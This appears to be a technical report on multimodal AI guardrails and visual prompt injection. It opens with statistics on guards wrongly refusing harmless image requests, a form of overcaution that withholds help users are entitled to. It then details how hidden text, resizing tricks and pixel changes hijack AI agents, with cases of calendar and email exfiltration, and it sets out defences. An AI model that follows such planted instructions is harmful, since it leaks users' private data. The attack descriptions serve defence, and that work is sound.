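In the guardrail study, GuardReasoner-VL blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests sent as images, and 81 of 100 harmless requests chosen because they sound suspicious. The figures for text were similar, at 14 and 76, so the false refusals come from the requests and not from the image format.

Even the lower rate would be a problem in practice. If one image request in 1,000 were harmful, and a guard caught 99% of the harmful requests and blocked 11% of the rest, only about one in 112 blocked requests would be harmful. On a social platform, a reviewer can check a flag later, but an assistant's user gets the refusal immediately.

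JudiAct, the guard developed by He and colleagues, therefore has four choices instead of two: allow, warn, review and refuse. In the fire example, the assistant should warn the user and explain how to get out safely. If the user asks whether to use a fire extinguisher whose label is illegible in the photograph, the assistant should first find out what type it is. The choice often depends on small details, and two human annotators initially agreed on 85.5% of cases.

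The researchers tested eight guards with the same answering model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Without a guard, 47.3% of its answers to SIUO were both safe and useful. Every guard lowered that share when it screened requests before the model answered, and the best result was 43.7%. Blocking removed some dangerous answers but also useful ones.

GuardReasoner-Omni-7B preserved more appropriate help when it checked finished answers than when it screened requests. Screening requests raised the average score on five tests of harmful requests from 76.5 to 92.7, but lowered the average on four tests of appropriate help from 67.2 to 47.8. When the guard checked answers instead, the averages were 90.1 and 61.5. However, checking answers makes the user wait longer, because the model has to write an answer before the guard can approve it.

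JudiAct did better on balance. Screening requests, it reduced attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 40.8% to 25.3% and raised the score for appropriate help to 69.8. But it still struggles with combinations. One test crosses two pictures of a lifting sling with two requests. If f is 1 when a picture and a request are dangerous together and 0 otherwise, the effect of the combination is

(f₀₀ − f₀₁) − (f₁₀ − f₁₁)

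where the first digit stands for the picture and the second for the request. Only the picture of the damaged part, combined with a request about lifting a load, is dangerous in this sense, so the result is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. JudiAct judged all four combinations correctly in 19 of 60 such groups. The model it was built from got none of the 60 right.

These benchmarks mix many kinds of harmless request, so an organisation needs its own measurements for the images its users send. A safety poster that forbids mixing two cleaning products contains the same words as a dangerous request. A news photograph may show weapons, and a medical figure may show a wound or a lethal dose. Tests should pair each of these images with an ordinary question, such as what the poster means, where the photographed event took place or what the red line in the medical figure represents.

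Pairing the same image with a second question, one the assistant should not answer as asked, shows whether the guard responds to the combination or only to the image. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) gives a sensible rule for building such pairs. Two people independently judge the image and each question on its own, then the image with each question. They keep an example only if they agree that every part is harmless alone and only one combination is unsafe.

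## Detecting instructions hidden in images

Suppose a supplier emails the clinic a flyer, and a receptionist asks an AI assistant to summarise it. A line on the flyer tells AI models to recommend the supplier's most expensive product. If the assistant follows it, the receptionist gets bad advice without knowing why. If the assistant can also open the clinic's calendar and send email, a different line could make it send the supplier a list of patients.

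In this kind of visual prompt injection, a third party prepares the image and the user is the victim. The instructions can take four forms:

- readable text, which anyone who looks closely at the image will notice
- low-contrast text, in a colour close to its background
- text that appears only after software has resized the image
- small changes to many pixels, which a computer has optimised to influence the model and which contain no readable words.

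### Readable and low-contrast text

An attacker doesn't always need to hide the text. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a simple test in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed instructions printed across a picture of a tiger. Success was closely related to model size, perhaps because larger models are better at reading text and following instructions.

In March 2026, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, measured what happens when an attacker tries to conceal the text. They drew instructions on ordinary photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. An attack succeeded if the model returned a word the researchers had chosen instead of describing the photograph. With large, bright purple text, 12 different wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. Concealment made the attack less reliable:

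| How the researchers drew the text | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Bright purple | 100% |
| One colour, close to the average of a plain area | 64% |
| Each letter matched to the background behind it | 25% |
| Each pixel blended with the pixel behind it | 10% |

Text size also affected success. Even bright purple text succeeded in only 38% of attempts at the largest of five small sizes, and never at the smallest. An attacker therefore has to keep the text clear enough for the model to read, which also makes OCR more likely to read it.

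The 64% figure would probably be lower in everyday use, because Nagaraja and colleagues sent the photographs without a question, so the hidden instruction was the only one the model received. They also estimated how visible the text was from differences between pixels, not by asking people what they could see.

### Screenshots in AI browsers

AI browsers make low-contrast text more dangerous because the assistant can act on websites where the user is logged in. Perplexity's Comet browser lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* showed that instructions in pale blue text on a yellow background could reach Comet's assistant through such a screenshot. The browser apparently extracted the words, possibly by OCR, and passed them to the model without separating them from the user's question. The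 instructions could then direct the assistant to use its browser tools.

Another browser, Fellou, resisted hidden text to some extent but followed visible instructions on a page. The user only had to ask the assistant to open the page, not summarize it, because Fellou then sent the page's content to its model.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They demonstrated the attacks but did not measure their success rate. Brave reported the Fellou problem on August 20 and the screenshot problem on October 1, and published both on October 21. Its report includes no reply from either company. Brave also found a prompt injection in Opera Neon, another AI browser, and temporarily withheld the details at Opera's request.

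According to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*, Brave had reported an earlier problem with instructions in a page's text in July 2025. Perplexity patched it within days, but a retest showed that the patch was incomplete.

### Text that appears after resizing

Resizing can give the model a different picture from the one the user sees. If software shrinks a picture from 400 × 400 pixels to 100 × 100 using nearest-neighbour sampling, the simplest method, it keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block and discards the other 15. The model then receives only 10,000 of the original 160,000 pixels.

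Now suppose somebody writes a word using only those 10,000 pixels. In the original, each stroke is a row of single black dots, and each dot is in a block with 15 white pixels. On a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, the average brightness of such a block is

(15 × 255 + 1 × 0) / 16 ≈ 239

From a normal distance, a person sees a very pale grey pattern, which would be easy to miss in a detailed photograph. The resized copy contains only the black dots, now side by side, so the model receives a solid black word.

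Other common methods combine several pixels but give some much more weight than others. Bicubic resizing, for example, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones. An attacker can change the pixels with the most weight and leave the rest almost unchanged.

The security company Trail of Bits used this weakness against commercial products in August 2025. Its report *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* lists successful attacks on Google's Gemini CLI (a command-line tool), Vertex AI Studio, the Gemini website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent service. The researchers first sent each system test patterns such as checkerboards and slanted edges to work out how it resized images, because an image made for one resizing method may fail with another.

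The most serious demonstration stole data from a Google Calendar. A user gave Gemini CLI a harmless-looking picture, and the resized copy contained instructions to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. Gemini CLI could reach the calendar through Zapier, a service that connects applications, and the connection ran every tool without the user's approval. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the resized picture. Vertex AI Studio showed the picture, but at its original size, so the user still couldn't see the instructions.

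According to a market analysis by AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but said the risk depended on users turning off safeguards. Trail of Bits describes the automatic approval as part of the default configuration for connecting Zapier. Both can be true, because a user who accepted Zapier's defaults could have turned off Google's confirmation step without realising it.

The company's report gives no success rates. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) automated the search for images that work after resizing, using Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to improve each attempt. Two versions of the method succeeded in 87 and 91 of 100 trials, but the trials used only 20 images. A separate count of unintended classifications or responses gave the same two percentages, so the success rate may include cases where the image changed the model's answer but didn't produce the intended one.

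### Large words at small sizes

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (November 2026) tested a different way of hiding text from the larger view. Their 300 images hide large letters in the texture of fabric, leaves or shadows, like the illusions that defeat moderation systems.

The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash to describe each image and any text in it. An attack succeeded if the model did not report the hidden text from the 512 × 512 pixel original but did report it from a smaller copy. The average success rate was 58.8% for 64 × 64 pixel copies, 17.7% for 128 × 128 and 5.6% for 336 × 336. Few assistants shrink pictures that far, since even OpenAI's "low" setting allows 512 pixels a side, but systems that give models thumbnails are more exposed.

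A model can also read a hidden instruction without following it. On test web pages, a Gemini 3 Flash agent reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases but took an action relevant to the attack in only 4%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30% and 3.7%. The same kinds of action occurred in 2.3% of baseline cases for Gemini and 1.7% for GPT-4o, so the hidden text added only five or six such actions per 300 cases for each model.

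### Pixel changes without readable text

An attacker can also influence a model without adding legible text to an image. A program repeatedly makes tiny changes to the image until an openly available vision encoder represents it with vectors similar to those of the attacker's message. The attacker relies on a commercial model representing the image in a similar way.

In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed each colour value in an image by at most 16 out of 255 levels. They combined these optimised changes with a very faint copy of the target text, and also optimised the text's size and angle.

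The tests covered two tasks, with 100 images each. In the captioning task, the attacker tried to make the model produce a chosen recommendation, such as looking something up online. In the task of answering questions about an image, the attacker tried to make it give a fixed wrong answer. Another AI model scored each response's similarity to the attacker's sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success.

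| Model | Captions, success | Captions, average similarity | Questions, success | Questions, average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.34 | 82% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.25 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.35 | 79% | 0.79 |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.03 | 2% | 0.02 |

The question results are strong evidence that the method can control short answers from some commercial models. The average similarity nearly equals the success rate, so the successful answers must have matched the target almost perfectly. Three weaker methods reached at most 3%, which suggests that the models rarely gave the wrong answer by chance.

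The caption results are less clear. For GPT-4o, 74% of attempts succeeded, but the average similarity over all attempts was only 0.34. Even if every failed attempt scored zero, the successful captions averaged no more than 0.34 / 0.74, or about 0.46, so many of them probably contained only part of the message or something loosely related to it. Neither task tested whether a model would send an email or take any other action.

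### Disturbing an answer or controlling it

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, show why the definition of success matters for this kind of attack. They also allowed changes of up to 16 levels, but they scored each answer twice, once for whether it had changed and once for whether it contained what the attacker wanted. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four small open models, each pair consisting of one answer to the original image and one to the altered version.

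| Result | Share of 6,615 pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| The meaning changed substantially | 46.6% |
| The answer contained anything related to the attacker's message | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The answer contained the message almost word for word | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The model BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs, and its answers never changed. The wording of the other three models' answers changed in almost every case, but only 1.1% of those answers contained anything the attacker wanted. For example, the target phrase was a request for a card number, but a model shown a shipping bill instead mentioned an account number and a bank. In one of the two successes, a model transcribing a screenshot of code inserted the attacker's web address.

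These results seem to conflict with those of Ding and colleagues, but the two studies used different methods. Ding and colleagues optimised each image for a particular message. Liu and Lao first made an image for the message, then used a ready-made noise generator called AnyAttack to transfer its effect to ordinary photographs. They suspect that this transfer loses the exact words. Ding and colleagues also tested AnyAttack, and it made commercial models give the target answer in at most 2% of cases, which agrees well with *VisInject*.

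*VisInject* therefore doesn't show that near-invisible injection always fails. But a study that counts any changed answer as a success could report a 66% success rate for an attack that almost never delivers its message. A changed answer can still cause harm, for instance if a model misreads a medicine label, but it doesn't carry out the attacker's instruction, such as sending them a list of patients.

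Liu and Lao also uploaded their best image to GPT-4o by hand. The model described distortion in the picture, read the original code correctly and did not produce the attacker's address. They tried this only once, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

### Using injection to protect pictures

People can use the same technique to discourage AI analysis of their own photographs. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ImageProtector, which makes almost invisible changes to a picture before its owner posts it. The changes are meant to make a model refuse any question about the picture, such as where it was taken or who is in it. The researchers report that this worked on six openly available models.

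The owner needs access to the inner workings of at least one model to calculate the changes, so the method targets people who analyse large numbers of photographs with free models. Adding noise, purifying the image and training the model further each weakened the protection, but also reduced accuracy or speed.

With this protection, a blind person who asks a model to describe a friend's photograph could get the same refusal as a stalker. A company that finds optimised pixel changes in an upload therefore can't assume that the sender meant to attack.

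### Messages in the last bits of pixels

Steganography means hiding a message inside another file so that nobody notices it. The best-known method for images replaces the least significant bit of each colour value with a bit of the message, so a value of 200 either stays the same or becomes 201. The change is invisible, but a program that reads those bits can recover the message exactly.

Such messages are fragile. Shrinking a picture fourfold in each direction by averaging merges every 16 pixel values, including their last bits, into one. JPEG compression describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, which normally scrambles the pixels' last bits.

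*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) reports that vision models followed instructions hidden in the least significant bits of pixel values in 18.9% of tests. The reported rate was 11.2% after three rounds of compression, noise and scaling. There are good reasons to doubt both figures.

The method scattered the message across the picture in an order set by a secret key. To read it, a model would need the key and would have to recover single bits from vectors that each represent hundreds of pixels. The definition of success was also broad. Its lowest level was a subtle influence on the answer, which a picture could have without the model reading the message.

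Pathade's comparison with visible text is also odd. Pathade reports a success rate of 8.2% for instructions written openly on images, less than half the rate for invisible ones, but Nagaraja and colleagues found a rate of at least 73% for bright text on GPT-4-turbo. The models and goals differed, but it is hard to see why a model would follow invisible instructions more often than visible ones.

The experiment does not show that defenders should prioritize messages hidden in the last bits of pixel values. Resizing an upload or saving it as a new JPEG normally destroys such messages without flagging any images, whereas Pathade's neural detector wrongly flagged 7.8% of legitimate ones. An agent that can run code could decode a message from the original file, but only if something else first told it to try.

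### What each check catches

No single check covers all four forms of injection, and several of the checks do not judge what the words say.

| Check | Can catch or prevent | Misses | Harmless signs and screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the user the resized image | Readable text, including text that appears after resizing | Very faint text and pixel changes | No automatic false alarms |
| Limit dimensions so that no resizing is needed | Text that depends on resizing | Text already readable in the original, and pixel changes | Rejects large ones, whatever they contain |
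| Resize by area-averaging | Words made of isolated pixels | Large illusions, ordinary text and pixel changes | Passes them, with small print a little softer |
| Compare the text at several sizes | Text that appears only in smaller copies | Text readable at every size, and pixel changes | Should rarely flag them |
| Run OCR on the exact model input | Readable text and some faint text | Lettering that OCR can't read, and pixel changes | Returns their words without judging them |
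| Classify the words as instructions | Words that resemble an attack | Unusual wording and anything OCR missed | Can flag ordinary instructions |

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads so that images don't need to be resized. If that is impractical, it wants every product, including command-line tools, to show users the image the model receives. The preview has to be made from the copy sent to the model, because a second program may resize the original differently. It also helps only if somebody looks at it, which is unlikely when an agent takes dozens of screenshots by itself.

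Area-averaging gives every original pixel equal weight. In the example with the white picture, each black dot becomes a pale grey pixel with a value of 239 instead of a black one, so the hidden word almost disappears. But averaging doesn't remove the large letters in an illusion. Zhao and colleagues tried several simple treatments on 100 of their images with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The attacks succeeded on 68% of the images without a defence, 67% with area-averaging, and 69% with area-averaging and JPEG compression combined.

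The paper's own defence, ScaleGuard, did better. It reads the text in one large view of the image and in nine smaller ones, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the image if words appear consistently in the smaller views but not in the large one. On 70 new images, ScaleGuard reduced attack success from 61.4% to 24.3%. In a test on 40 images with an attack adapted to the defence, it reduced success from 42.5% to 15.0%.

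ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 matching harmless images, and none of the 40 in the second test. With 70 images, the actual false positive rate could still be about 4%. The images came from the same set of generated scenes, so the result doesn't directly cover signs and screenshots. These should cause few problems, though, because their small print is readable in the large view and disappears in the smaller ones, which is the opposite of the pattern ScaleGuard detects. The researchers have not reported how much time the ten views add.

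OCR is most useful on the exact image the model receives, because running it on the original misses words that appear after resizing. Running it again on a copy with stronger contrast can reveal faint text. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend OCR but did not test whether it would have caught their own attacks. They also suggest giving the main model a written description instead of the image. This keeps the pixels from the main model, but the hidden instruction could still influence the model that writes the description.

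After finding text in an image, a detector must still distinguish attacks from the ordinary instructions that are common in signs and screenshots. A classifier trained to look for commands could flag a door sign directing visitors to reception, a web page instructing users to click "Confirm", or a notice asking patients to ignore the previous notice. It could also flag a news article that quotes a real attack.

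Even a low false positive rate can interrupt many tasks when an agent takes many screenshots. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2% of harmless screenshots and its errors were independent, about 64% of tasks with 50 screenshots would have at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower because successive screenshots often show the same page. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through, and PromptGuard already missed most of the PDFs with hidden instructions.

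It helps to treat a text's concealment and its wording as separate evidence. A visible sign that says "click here" is ordinary, but the same words in nearly invisible type deserve a closer look. Faded receipts, watermarks and print showing through from the back of a page are also faint, so faintness alone is a better reason to review an image than to reject it.

None of these checks deals with optimised pixel changes. Adding noise or heavily processing the image may weaken such changes, but it can also make the model less accurate on harmless pictures. BLIP-2 completely resisted the attacks in *VisInject*, possibly because it has a smaller input size or because it compresses an image into 32 vectors, but Liu and Lao did not test these explanations separately.

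A developer could put the checks in this order:

1. Open the upload and resize it by area-averaging to dimensions that the service won't shrink again.
2. Save the result as a new file and use that file for the preview, for OCR and for the model.
3. Run OCR on the file, on a copy with stronger contrast and on several smaller copies.
4. Send words that appear only in the altered copies for review, even if they don't look like instructions.
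5. Classify the remaining words with the user's request and the source of the image as context. A "delete" button is normal on a settings page but strange on a supplier's flyer.
6. Give an image that passes no extra authority. The assistant should still ask the receptionist before it sends anything from the calendar.

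## Limiting what a successful injection can do

Detection will miss some hidden instructions, and models follow some of the ones that get through. The clinic should therefore assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and limit the damage by restricting what its assistant can read and do.

### How often agents still follow injected instructions

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model. The rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. The system card from February 2026 gives much higher rates for the same model when it used extended thinking and operated a computer through its graphical interface:

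| Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| 200 | On | 57.1% |

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. The actual rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some test scenarios probably resisted every attack. The last two rates equal 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests that the test may have had only 14 scenarios.

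Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, that no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. With a sample of that size, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2%. In a general injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on prompt injection in the November card, which is the place to look for current figures.

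OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a buyer can't compare that description with Anthropic's percentages. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks rarely succeeded in direct chat but succeeded more often through tools and external content, which would include an emailed invoice.

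*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a spring 2026 comparison in which attacks succeeded within 100 attempts at rates of up to 75.6% for Google's Gemini models and 4.8% for Mythos Preview. That comparison predates Gemini 4. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, so that model seems hard to hijack but not immune.

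The results for screen-reading agents are the closest to the clinic's situation, but a screen also contains ordinary text, so these results don't measure how often instructions hidden in pictures succeed.

### Following one invoice

Suppose a supplier emails the clinic an invoice as an image. The receptionist asks the assistant to schedule the payment for a day when the manager is free and to tell the supplier the date. The assistant can read email, open the calendar and send messages. At each step, the clinic can withhold something that the task doesn't require:

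| Step | What the assistant needs | What the clinic can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Open the email | This message and its attachment | The rest of the mailbox |
| Read the invoice | The image | All tools and all other data |
| Identify the supplier | The clinic's own list of suppliers | Any email address or bank account printed on the invoice |
| Choose a date | The times when the manager is free | Appointment titles and patient names |
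| Add a reminder | Permission to create entries in a payments calendar | Permission to edit other calendars or invite outsiders |
| Tell the supplier | A fixed message with the invoice number and the date | Free text, attachments and other recipients |
| Report to the receptionist | Plain text | Remote images and clickable links |

With these limits in place, the assistant can't send out a list of patients even if an invoice contains a hidden instruction to do so, because the assistant has no such list and can't choose the recipient. The clinic doesn't have to predict how an attacker will word or hide the instruction. The image could still cause the assistant to record the wrong amount, so somebody should compare the amount with the order before paying.

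### Least privilege and fixed actions

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions its task requires. Tenten, a software company, recommends read-only access by default, separate permission for each kind of change, and credentials that expire quickly. Without quick expiry, an attacker who steals a password from the assistant can use it for months.

Each restriction also stops the assistant from doing some useful tasks. If it sees only free and busy times, it can't answer "When is Mrs Keller's next appointment?" The clinic could give that job to a second assistant that reads the calendar but never opens outside email. To estimate how much each restriction would limit the assistant, the clinic can count how many of a month's real requests it would block.

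A fixed action list restricts the assistant further by replacing the general command for sending email with actions such as "confirm payment date", which has one field for the supplier and one for the date. Software fills in the address and the wording. This limits how much information can leak, because a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. A date within the next 90 days carries about 6.5 bits and a choice among 30 suppliers about 4.9, but a 500-character free-text field can hold about 30 patients' names.

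A single unrestricted field can defeat this protection. If the assistant copies the invoice number from the image and the software accepts any characters, the invoice number is also a free-text field. The software should check the number against the usual format, or leave it out and use the clinic's own order number.

### Separating reading from planning

An ordinary agent reads the invoice and decides what to do next in the same conversation, so text in the image can influence every later step. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, a design called the dual LLM pattern. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes CaMeL, a task goes through these steps:

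1. A planning model receives the user's request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the due date, the interpreter gives the invoice to a second, quarantined model, which extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable. The planning model doesn't receive it.
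5. The interpreter passes the variable to the calendar or email tool, as the program specifies.

An instruction in the invoice can make the quarantined model return a false due date, but it can't add a line to the program.

Separation alone does not protect the data the program handles. If the program sends a message to "the address on the invoice", an attacker can print their own address there. The program still runs as the planning model wrote it, but the message goes to the attacker.

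CaMeL therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value and checks them before each tool call. In a simple version of this idea, each value has a list of sources it came from and a list of people who may read it. When the program combines values a and b into c, the tags combine as well:

sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

When the interpreter combines two values, the result has the sources of both, but only people allowed to read both may read it. Suppose staff and the supplier may read the invoice, but only staff may read the calendar. Only staff may then read a message that quotes both, so the interpreter will not send it to the supplier. A second rule can reject any recipient address whose sources include the invoice.

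Somebody has to write these rules, which in CaMeL are small Python functions, and they will sometimes block legitimate work. For example, the supplier delivering a wheelchair may need to know that a patient is coming on Thursday. The assistant then has to ask a person to approve the exception.

A program can also pass on untrusted text unnoticed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives an example, involving web text rather than images, in which a user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The planning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a program that fetched the raw text of each page, pasted it into the "feedback", and put this into the task description for the agent that sends messages. The website text became part of that agent's instructions, which the paper calls boundary laundering. Designs with several agents therefore need to pass outside content as labelled data, separate from the task.

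### Agents that operate a screen

Early tests of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a simulated benchmark whose tools return structured data. Separating planning from reading the screen is harder for an agent that clicks through applications, because it normally needs a new screenshot before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write the whole program without seeing the screen, including steps for handling any login page or cookie notice. A vision model then read the screenshots and supplied the details the program needed, such as where a button was.

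These programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo programs. About half of each program consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The table shows how many of the tasks that each agent had solved without separation it could still solve with it:

| Agent | Solved without separation | Still solved with one program | Still solved within five programs |
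|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The paper's headline figure of 57% for large models counts a task as solved if any of five programs works. On a real computer, someone would have to identify the program that worked, and a failed one might already have sent an email. With a single program, Claude kept only 28% of its tasks.

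These percentages leave out tasks that an agent solved only with separation. On all 339 automatically graded tasks, UI-TARS solved 60 without separation, 51 with one program and 77 with up to three. The loss was therefore small for this weak agent, which benefited from a stronger planner. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Fides, a similar design that calls the planning model again before every action, used 29.6 times as many.

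In return, text on the screen can't add new actions to the program, but it can still influence which existing branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if the program includes a step for closing any cookie notice, the agent might click an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice and end up on another website.

The researchers tried two defences against branch steering. One compared the screenshot with the page's code, which stopped the fake notice in simple banner advertisements but not in interactive ones. The other used independent models to check the first model's answer. It did not reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones, and it missed an attack based on small pixel changes even at a setting that caused many false alarms. It also raised token use to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

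The experiment left out CaMeL's rules about data because they are hard to apply to clicks. A rule can check the recipient of an email, but "click at this position" could open a menu or delete a file. The clinic's assistant should therefore use the programming interfaces of the calendar and mail system where they exist, and operate the screen only for programs that have none.

### Asking for confirmation

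Some actions are too consequential to leave to rules. Tenten recommends that a person approve anything irreversible after seeing its target, scope and expected change. For the clinic, that person should see the recipient's full address and the exact message. Software should take both from the pending tool call, because a hijacked model could describe an email to a stranger as "confirmation to supplier".

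Confirmation requests work only if people read them. If the receptionist has to approve every calendar lookup, she will probably start clicking "yes" automatically. It makes sense to ask only when information leaves the clinic, when an action is hard to undo, or when a recipient or bank account came from outside. In the separated designs, the whole program exists before the assistant opens the invoice, so a person can instead approve it once.

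The confirmation step also has to stay in place when products are connected to each other. In the attack on Gemini CLI, a connected service ran every tool without requiring confirmation, so the user had no chance to stop the theft of calendar data.

An automatic reviewer can check more actions than a person can. Tenten reports that when a feature called Auto-Review was on, unintended behaviour in OpenAI's internal computer-use test fell from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These aren't injection rates. A reviewer that reads the same image as the agent could follow the same hidden instruction, so giving it only the user's request and the proposed action is safer.

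### Links, images and diagrams that carry data out

An assistant can leak data even if it has no permission to send email. Willison identifies three conditions that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Displaying an answer can be enough to send data out. If the answer contains a picture stored on another server, the receptionist's computer automatically requests it and sends that server the picture's web address, which can contain private data. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if the receptionist clicks it.

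Willison describes a flaw of this kind that the security company Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker's instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email, put private data in the address of a link. Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen other products.

Microsoft fixed that flaw, but a researcher, Adam Logue, found another way to extract data, using diagrams. Copilot could draw diagrams from Mermaid, a text format for describing them, and these diagrams could contain links. According to daily.dev's summary of Logue's account, instructions in an Excel file made Copilot collect recent emails, encode them and put them in the link behind a fake login button in a diagram. When the user clicked the button, the data went to the attacker's server. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration*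 (2025) notes that a single click was enough.

Microsoft's fix was to remove interactive content from the diagrams. The attack used text in a spreadsheet, but the fix closes the channel however the instructions arrive, so it would also work if they were in an image. Users can no longer click on the diagrams, which is a small loss for most of them.

Encoding the emails also defeats a text filter that searches outgoing links for names. Even if the encoding doubles the length, an address of 2,000 characters can hold 1,000 characters of email. The clinic should therefore restrict where links and images can lead, instead of trying to recognise private data inside them:

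- Block remote images in the assistant's answers, or load them only from the clinic's own server.
- Convert diagrams to plain pictures before displaying them.
- Turn links into plain text unless they lead to an approved website. An approved website that forwards visitors to other addresses can still leak data.
- Apply the same limits to calendar invitations, shared documents and any code the assistant runs, since all of them can contact other computers.

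### Page images in a search index

Some assistants search a private collection before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A multimodal version stores pictures of pages as well as text. It finds the pictures whose vectors are closest to the vector of the user's question or upload and gives them to the model.

If the clinic redacts a name in the stored text but leaves the old page image in the index, the model can still receive the name. Deleting the name from the original PDF doesn't update the index. Thumbnails and cached answers may also contain the name.

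*Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, October 2026) tested how many stored pictures an outsider could extract from systems that answer with an image, such as a similar scan or a relevant page. The attacker could only upload pictures and type harmless requests. The attacker added faint text to each upload instructing the model to copy the image it had retrieved, then used the images recovered so far to reach new parts of the collection.

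The table shows the results of 2,500 queries with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Preview as the model:

| Collection | Stored images | Images retrieved | Copies by matching details | Copies by matching pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 79,793 | 909 (1.1%) | 593 | 264 |
| Scanned documents | 10,537 | 1,043 (9.9%) | 566 | 318 |
| General web pictures | 14,154 | 631 (4.5%) | 416 | 98 |

Matching details is the looser test, and it accepted between 5.2% and 12.7% of unrelated image pairs, so those counts are somewhat too high. The model also often copied the attacker's own upload instead of the retrieved image. For documents, 613 distinct copies matched the upload and 566 matched the retrieved page, though some may have matched both because the uploads partly consisted of earlier copies. A copied page is less useful to an attacker if its text is illegible, as it often was with Lumina, the other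 model tested.

Moving the instruction from the typed request into the image made little difference. In a shorter test with 500 queries per collection, the attack recovered 585 images when the instruction was in the picture and 607 when it was in the typed request. Jica and colleagues built the systems themselves from public images and ran no injection detector, so the results are for undefended systems. They did not test redacted documents.

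They propose several defences but tested none of them:

- Run OCR on uploads and check the words for instructions. This is cheap, but an assistant for documents receives pages full of text, so false alarms could be common.
- Compare each answer with the retrieved images and block near-copies. This works however the attacker delivers the instruction, but it also blocks a doctor who legitimately asks for a similar scan.
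- Look for unusual series of queries and limit their number.
- Train models to treat words in images as data rather than instructions.

A query limit would probably help less than it seems. In a separate run on the scanned documents, the first 500 queries reached 335 pages, about a third as many as 2,500 queries did. An attacker can also use several accounts.

Controlling what the index contains and who can search it is more reliable for the clinic. After redacting a document, the clinic should delete the old page images, previews, vectors and cached answers, then build new ones from the redacted file. The system should also check each user's permissions before it searches. A receptionist's query then never retrieves a page she isn't allowed to open, so an instruction hidden in her upload can't make the model copy that page.

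## Testing the pipeline before and after release

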